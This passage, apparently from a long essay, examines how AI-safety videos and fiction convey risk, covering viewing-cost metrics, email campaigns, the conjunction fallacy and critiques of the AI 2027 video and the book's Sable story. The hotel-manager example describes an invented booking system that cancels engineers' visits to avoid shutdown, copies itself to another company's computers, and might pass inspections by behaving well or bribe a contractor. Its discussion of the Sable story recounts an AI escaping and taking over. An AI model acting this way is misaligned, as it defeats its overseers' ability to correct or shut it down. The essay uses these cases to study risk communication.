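The third video combines both approaches. It adapts the fictional story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the reasoning behind it, and includes interviews with people who hold different views of the book. One viewer commented that the video didn't make clear why Sable, the story's AI, acted as it did in the part about extinction. Another thought the script might be too technical for the general public and asked whether the team had tested it on audiences. We can't tell from two comments what most viewers understood. But Sable's reasons connect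 the story to the argument, so a viewer who misses them could, like Carla, worry for the wrong reason.

### Putting a price on attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare AI-safety channels by how much useful attention each produced per dollar. They calculated what they called quality-adjusted viewer minutes:

views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

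They then divided the result by the cost, including the value of unpaid work. The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Creators supplied some of these figures. Where they didn't, Abramovitch assumed people watched a third of each video.

The evaluator judges the other three terms. Audience quality is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world, and higher for someone with more influence or resources. Fidelity measures how important a video's message is and how well the video conveys it. An average video by Robert Miles scores 1. Alignment runs from −1, for the opposite of the message the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to 1, for exactly that message.

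The ranking depends heavily on these judgements. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from AI interviews on TikTok, thought Abramovitch had scored them too low and published his own weights. He also corrected the viewing figures to about 4.15 million minutes. With Abramovitch's cost figure of $26,000, that is about 160 minutes per dollar before any adjustment.

| | Abramovitch's weights | Trazzi's weights |
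|---|---|---|
| Audience quality | 2 | 3 |
| Fidelity | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Alignment | 0.5 (implied by the total) | 0.75 |
| All three multiplied | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted minutes per dollar | 16 | 160 |

Abramovitch put good channels at roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi's clips would be among the good channels under Trazzi's weights but far below them under Abramovitch's, even though the two don't disagree about how long people watched. Trazzi has an interest in the result, but Abramovitch's scores are also based on his own viewing and on conversations, and he encouraged readers to substitute their own.

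Fidelity is the weight in the formula closest to comprehension, and the only one researchers could partly replace with a measurement, by asking viewers to explain the argument after watching. Abramovitch instead judged how well each video conveyed its message. This is risky because the video that seems clearest may teach the least, as in Muller's experiment.

Using minutes as the basic unit also matters. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suspected that viewers get far less from the hundredth minute than from the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217, ahead of AI in Context with 36 and Miles with 7. Abramovitch replied that extra minutes lose some value, but too little to matter much. He would rather have five or six million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one. Messinger added that a story needs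 a certain length, so a producer can't simply replace one 45-minute video with nine short ones.

The Existential Risk Observatory's founder offered a different calculation, which is closer to what campaigners want to know because it includes a measured effect on beliefs. The organisation's surveys suggested that 22% of people were lastingly more aware of AI as an extinction risk after seeing a media item, and it estimated that its media work had changed about 1.8 million people's minds. But the audience figures come mostly from newspaper circulation, which the founder thought might be too high, and buyers may skip the article. The 22% also depends on the Observatory's generous measure of awareness.

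### Minutes or emails?

Trazzi's main objection was to the formula's purpose. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), he argues that evaluators who want people to act should multiply views by the share of viewers who do what a video asks, instead of counting minutes.

His example is a May 2025 video in which Siliconversations, a small channel, urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video used a tool from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations, a much larger channel, also made a video with ControlAI. That video had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations. Even if it had led to 2,000 emails, that would have been only one for every 700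 views.

Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to send an email, while most videos discuss AI risk and leave a link underneath. This is plausible and useful to campaigners, but it means the comparison shows the effect of asking more than the effect of explaining. Many people who click on a video about stopping AI from killing them probably already think it might. They could send an email without changing their minds or learning any of the argument, and one person may send several.

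Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted results such as career changes, protests and letters to governments. He defended minutes watched as an imperfect proxy because he thought people were much more likely to act after a long video than a very short one. Trazzi acknowledged that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted too, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Neither had data linking minutes watched to later actions across channels, which they would need to settle the matter.

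Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, argued that because YouTube was built for advertising, it records whether people watched but not whether they understood or changed their minds. He suggested calling the analysis a study of cost per view.

Percy suggests putting questions inside the video instead. At the beginning and end of his AI workshops, participants say how important they think the AI revolution is. The share comparing it to the evolution of humans typically rises from about 10% to 40%, while the share comparing it to the internet falls from about 20% to almost nothing. This is more than YouTube can show, but the questions measure belief rather than comprehension, and the workshops have no control group. The same method could test understanding if participants had to apply the argument to a new case.

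### One short film and one documentary

Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) is a 27-minute drama about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next series. They argue over what it would want and why nobody could stop it, so viewers hear objections and replies, much as in Muller's dialogue. This format makes it one of the more promising pieces of AI fiction for teaching, but no published study appears to have tested what its viewers learn.

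The film had about 507,000 views when a commenter applied the formula to it in 2025. If people watched a third of its 27 minutes on average, they watched about 4.6 million minutes in total. The commenter divided this by the $20,000 prize the film won and got 228 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. The equivalent for the AI 2027 video is 525 (84 million minutes for $160,000). However, the one-third share is an assumption, and the prize is not the film's cost. Trazzi believes Shepherd spent less than $20,000, not counting her own time.

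Trazzi expects *Writing Doom* to change a viewer's mind more than the average of five videos about AI 2027 would, because it adds something new. But the first of those five would also be new to someone unfamiliar with AI safety, so his point applies best to people who already watch several AI-safety channels.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached cinemas in March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, is anxious about the world his child will grow up in and interviews prominent supporters and critics of AI. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes it as a film for mainstream audiences that offers experts little new. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin began their discussion of it on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast with *The Day After*, the television film about nuclear war. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*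 had left him "greatly depressed", and later that it had changed his thinking.

Reagan's diary is better evidence than a view count because it records a viewer's reaction at the time. But he was only one viewer, and filmmakers can't expect a president to watch. He was also receiving military briefings and negotiating with the Soviet Union, so we can't know what he would have done without the film.

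The available evidence on *The AI Doc* consists mostly of reviews and discussions. The reviewer in Harbingers' Magazine's *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist* felt that she had learned a great deal but was exactly as anxious as before. But she didn't have to explain the film's arguments, so she may not have learned them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, complains that the optimists in the film offer little beyond the claim that technology has been good for people before. A newcomer might notice this weakness too, or might find the optimists more likeable. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, reports that the film ends by urging everyone to talk about AI more. Screenings can at least give people an occasion to do that. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* describes a 2026 screening followed by a discussion with five professors. As with *The Day After*,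 nobody could credit the film alone with any change in that audience.

### From viewers to emails and careers

The largest body of behavioural evidence comes from ControlAI, which reports helping people in the United States send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. Sending a message takes more effort than moving a slider in a survey, but the total doesn't show how many people wrote, how many had seen a video, or how many were newcomers.

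It is also unclear how much the messages achieve. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to about five to ten members of Parliament supporting the group's campaign statement. That is at least 1,000 emails per member. *Talking to Congress* is more encouraging about the United States, where it found that fewer than 50 personalised messages can be enough for an office to consider a request. But considering a request takes much less commitment than supporting a statement, and personalised messages may work better than emails from an online tool. The same post warns that good studies are scarce and that one dissertation on the subject found mostly null results.

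Career changes are a rarer and more valuable outcome. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI-safety creators they watched. He reports that everyone named Robert Miles first, and that three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. These accounts are good evidence that a video can prompt someone to move into the field, but not of how often this happens, because Abramovitch met most of these people around a venue and a weekly social event in San Francisco, where interest in AI safety is far more common than among YouTube viewers.

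Suppose a million people watch a video, and 100 of them later enter the field and name it as their starting point. If 70 of them would have entered anyway, through a friend or another video, the video recruited 30. Someone who interviews only people in the field will hear from those 100 but not from the other 999,900 viewers, some of whom may have found the video absurd or become too anxious to look at the subject again.

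Surveys of people who have already joined a movement have the same problem. In the 2024 survey of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. This shows that many members value its work, but the survey didn't include people who read the same material and lost interest.

People who enter the field have usually seen more than one piece of content about it. Abramovitch thinks people often engage for one to three years before making a major career change. Trazzi says he learned about *AI 2027* by listening to an interview with two of its authors, reading the full report, watching two videos about it and then editing clips from more interviews. He felt he understood more each time, but he still missed much of the background research. He was already making AI-safety videos for a living,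 so a newcomer who watches nine minutes of one video probably takes away much less.

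## Can a gripping story leave people with the wrong idea?

Someone who watches only nine minutes of the 34-minute AI 2027 video may miss its argument, but someone who watches it all can still overestimate how likely its scenario is. The video shows one future in detail, and people tend to find a future more likely once they have pictured it or heard how it might come about. Writers who use stories to explain AI risk know about this problem, and at least one spent years warning others about it.

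### Why detail sounds likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.

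The second future can't be more likely than the first, because every world with an invasion and a suspension is also a world with a suspension. Yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described several examples of this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. The table shows average estimates (geometric means) from groups that each saw only one version.

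| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The invasion gives the two governments a reason to break off relations, and people find an event easier to believe when it has a reason. Novelists and scenario writers supply such reasons all the time. In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tells readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

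The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Students who read only about a flood may have forgotten that an earthquake could cause one, in which case 2.2% was too low. A story about AI could correct an underestimate by showing a reader a danger they had overlooked. It could also raise a reasonable estimate too high, and the reader would have no way of telling which had happened.

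Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a detailed story. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some students to also explain the imagined result made no difference. Carroll interprets the findings to mean that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

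The effect has limits. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Emotion also seems to matter. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined 90 events involving people they knew, such as an upsetting meeting. They rated the bad events they had imagined four times that day at 2.77 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 2.27 for those they had imagined once. Repetition also made good events seem more plausible, but the change for neutral events was too small to distinguish from chance. The emotional events had started out less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition only brought them level.

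A commenter on the launch post for the AI 2027 video had already read the scenario and found the video more emotional. If these experiments carry over to films, such a viewer might also find the scenario more plausible the second time, even if the video contained no new evidence. But the students in the experiments imagined events in their own lives, which is different from watching an actor describe the end of the world.

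### One route or many

Each uncertain event a story depends on makes the whole story less likely. If the invented story about Priya, the hotel night manager, depends on six events, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened, there is about a 26% chance that all six will happen.

| Event | Chance that the story has gone this way so far |
|---|---|
| The hotel chain lets the booking system manage staff calendars | 80% |
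| Training has given the system the goal of filling rooms at any cost | 64% |
| The system works out that engineers may switch it off | 51% |
| It cancels their visits | 41% |
| Nobody except Priya notices | 33% |
| It copies itself to another company's computers before anyone acts | 26% |

A reader could find every event believable and still be fairly sure that the story won't happen, since there is a 74% chance that at least one event goes differently. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises in the same way, but his premises are broad claims about the world, while many of Priya's events could be replaced by others. For example, a booking system that can't cancel visits might pass its inspections by behaving well, and one that never gets access to calendars might bribe a contractor.

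The 26% is therefore the chance of one route to an escaped system, and the chance of an escape by any route is at least as high. If three other routes each had a 10% chance, and no two routes could happen together, the total would be 56%. A reader can underestimate the danger by rejecting all of it because one scene seems far-fetched, or overestimate the chance of this particular story because every scene seems plausible.

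An outcome can't be more likely than a step that every route to it shares, however many routes there are. Every version of Priya's story needs a system with a goal that nobody intended. A sceptic who gives that a 30% chance should give the story's outcome no more than 30%. To judge a scenario, readers have to separate the steps that every route needs from the details that the author could have changed, but a well-made plot makes both feel equally inevitable.

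### A warning against fiction, and a book with a story in it

Yudkowsky made a broader complaint about stories in October 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the films more like history from another planet than like prophecies, as when somebody asks whether building a smart AI "didn't lead to" nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

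His first objection is that storytellers choose events for their entertainment value. He quotes Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, because heroes who fight off robots are more fun to watch. Even a writer who wanted to forecast honestly would have trouble, because a character has to walk through one door, and the author can't write that she had a 30% chance of carrying a sword.

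He also objects that a film shapes which questions people discuss. Somebody who starts from *The Matrix* asks whether AI will really put people in capsules, when the hard part is working out which of countless possibilities deserve attention. The film also suggests a war between two sides, which leaves out the many different kinds of mind that people might build. Yudkowsky admits to making this kind of mistake himself. In an argument about brain implants, he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by pointing out that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about somebody who didn't exist.

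Yudkowsky's evidence comes from his own conversations, and surveys suggest that the films dominate most people's thinking less than he feared. But he is right that an invented scene is not an observation of what AI systems do, however many people make the mistake of treating it as one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares nevertheless devoted the second of three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story. In it, a fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI named Sable, which escapes and eventually destroys humanity. They write in the book's online notes, *Resources for Part II*, that the story isn't a prediction and that any particular path is unlikely. They included it because stories can be compelling in ways that "dry reason cannot", and because they see value in imagining the future concretely.

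Their longer answer, *Why did you pick this setup?*, explains that the story ties together the abstract arguments in Part I, and that some people feel the danger more strongly after picturing one way it could lead to ruin. The case itself is supposed to rest on Part I. They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories with the same ending, but lacked the time and space. They set the story close to the present because that was easier to write, but they are unsure whether such events will happen soon.

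This is mostly consistent with the 2007 warning against treating fiction as evidence, because here the fiction illustrates an argument that stands on its own. Still, their hope that the danger will feel more real relies on the same tendency that Carroll's experiment showed, and it would work as well for a false argument as for a true one.

A story can mislead people into worrying too little as well as too much. In another note, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that of the plausible courses of events, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible one because a sudden leap would have felt less believable. A reader could easily conclude that an AI takeover would give people time to notice it, which the authors don't believe.

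Reviewers disagree about whether the book handles this well. Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* that the story has appropriate caveats that it is only an example. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book illustrates vague theory with parables instead of giving evidence. Both descriptions could be right, because labeling the story as an example doesn't strengthen the book's theory.

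Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write their own detailed story of how events unfold. They report that optimistic versions tend to make AI unrealistically weak or easy to control. The exercise may expose an assumption the reader hadn't noticed. But a detailed happy ending depends on a chain of uncertain events, so being unable to write a believable one is only weak evidence that no good outcome exists.

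### What critics say the AI 2027 video left out

Floyd's AI 2027 video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), is structured around its story, and any reasoning has to fit around that. The original scenario has five appendices of research that viewers may never read.

A critic commenting on the makers' retrospective thought the video should have emphasised three caveats. First, the forecast depends heavily on its authors' own guesses. Second, other critics argue that the model's structure largely fixes the early date, whatever data goes in. Third, the forecast extends a graph by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and some researchers think the graph can't support such predictions.

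In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the original scenario against a physicist's critique of its model. He argues that the physicist expects the precision of physics, while people have to make decisions about AI anyway and benefit from seeing others' estimates and reasons. This is a good defence of a report that publishes its reasoning, but a weaker defence of a video whose viewers may see the estimate without the reasons.

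The same commenter objected that the video implies most experts agree with the scenario. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AI that matches humans across the board. In a 2023 survey, researchers' median dates for such AI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. These surveys don't show what experts think in late 2026, but both existed when the video came out, so the makers could have mentioned them. The surveys are mainly about when and how such AI will arrive, and a researcher who expects it in 2050 may still think people could lose control of it.

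Matt Reardon mainly complained that the video doesn't make an argument. He thought the channel's second video, about Grok, did better. The makers had hoped that a story would draw in strangers, and they wrote in their retrospective that it also keeps people watching and lets them "sit back and listen". They list references to serious researchers among the likely reasons for the video's success. These choices make sense for holding an audience, but a viewer who sits back and trusts the experts on screen will have trouble noticing when the reasoning skips a step or an opposing view is left out.

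Not everyone sat back. Another commenter showed the video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype.

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, doubted that unreliable AI agents could improve as much in six months as the scenario required, citing earlier broken promises such as driverless cars by 2017. In early 2026 the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the measurable ones was about two-thirds as fast as predicted, and that most of the descriptive ones were on schedule.

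That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, although the forecasters graded their own work and the first year was presumably the easiest to predict. The AI-safety argument depends most on the claim that a highly capable system would have unintended goals and could act on them without anyone stopping it. The grades cover that claim much less well than they cover the speed of progress, and a forecaster could be right about the speed but wrong about the goals.

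Viewers may remember the date better than the reasons. According to one critic, 2027 wasn't the median forecast of any of the people who wrote the scenario, who claimed only that it was a plausible year. If 2027 passes without a takeover, viewers who learned only that "AI takes over in 2027" will think the argument has been refuted, even though the missed date doesn't change the reasons a system might resist correction.

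### Is it enough to make people worry?

A story could be worth telling even if it doesn't teach people the reasons to worry, provided that their worry is justified. This issue came up in the comments on Tabi Ward's study, in which texts about one victim raised concern slightly more than statistics did. In their post, the researchers took no position on whether raising concern is good, but mentioned that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power.

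The post also criticised an example from AI-safety writing, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells, as too hard to picture as dangerous. A commenter replied that the example was meant to explain a technical problem, not to worry anyone. He favoured vivid writing that gives people correct intuitions. He argued that concern might be a good sign if people have understood something true, but is otherwise a bad target. One of the researchers agreed that their outcome measure was imprecise.

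Still, it is arguably reasonable for voters to worry about AI because well-informed people do, since they rely on other people's judgment on most subjects. Few people who supported treaties on nuclear testing could have explained how fallout forms, and nobody has time to study every danger that governments deal with. But this depends on an honest account of what well-informed people believe. If a film hides a real disagreement among experts, viewers are trusting a consensus that doesn't exist, which makes the complaint about the AI 2027 video more serious for a campaigner than it might seem.

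Carla, who thinks robots will hate us, might support a ban on human-shaped robots but see no reason to inspect a hotel's booking software. A campaigner might still be glad of her signature on a petition for safety testing. But if the campaigner knows why she is signing and doesn't correct her, the campaigner is taking advantage of her mistake.

Some critics of persuasion in the AI-safety community call a technique a "symmetric weapon" if it works as well for false claims as for true ones. Emotional music is an example, whereas a proof persuades careful readers only if it is sound. One defender of *AI 2027* thinks it ranks near the top among accessible works that try to be convincing only if their claims are true, but other commenters reply that it also uses plenty of symmetric techniques. A producer can't do without music and suspense, but can also include something viewers can check.

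### Stating objections and answering them

A message can include objections without becoming less persuasive. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised objections and answered them persuaded people slightly more than messages that left objections out, while messages that raised objections without answering them persuaded people slightly less. This would explain why estimates of extinction risk tended to fall in AI Impacts' survey when people read a list of unanswered counterarguments.

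Two-sided messages may also hold up better against later counterarguments. In an experiment that Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published in 1953, students heard a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union was years away from producing atomic bombs in large numbers. One version also covered the main points on the other side. Some students later heard the opposite case, which wiped out nearly all of the one-sided talk's effect but left most of the two-sided talk's effect intact. Someone who watches a video about AI risk today will probably hear soon afterwards that language models are just "prediction tools", so they would benefit from hearing that objection and a reply to it first.

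Objections are harder to raise and answer in a story than in an essay, because a character needs a reason to raise them and the discussion interrupts the plot. If stories persuade partly by keeping people from thinking of objections, including them could also reduce the story's persuasive advantage, though no experiment seems to have tested this with stories about AI.

A fiction writer also decides which character wins the argument. One reader of a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky complained that he had sneaked in evidence that made his refutations look stronger than they were. The reader thought most of the losing character's arguments were bad anyway, but objected to the plot settling the matter.

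Priya's story could have the same problem. Suppose she pulls the plug at a colleague's urging and the system keeps running from another building. The scene is exciting, but the plug failed because the author wanted it to. If the colleague instead asks why a booking system would mind being switched off, and Priya answers by asking how many rooms it could fill afterwards, the reader can check her reasoning without trusting the author. The colleague could also be right about something, for example that the company could have limited what the system was allowed to do.

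A filmmaker can also explain things outside the story. The third AI in Context video had 40 minutes to cover both Sable's story and the book's main arguments. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the team simplified the plot and made Sable more like today's systems. In the book, Sable thinks in long strings of numbers and works as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. In the video, it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, so viewers don't have to accept two speculative inventions before they reach the argument.

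The page that accompanies the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, and to sources on how realistic the story is. This serves curious viewers better than the scenario alone, but they have to leave the video and read several essays to get the full objections. Stories are most useful for people who would never start an essay, and those viewers will probably hear only the objections the filmmakers put on screen.
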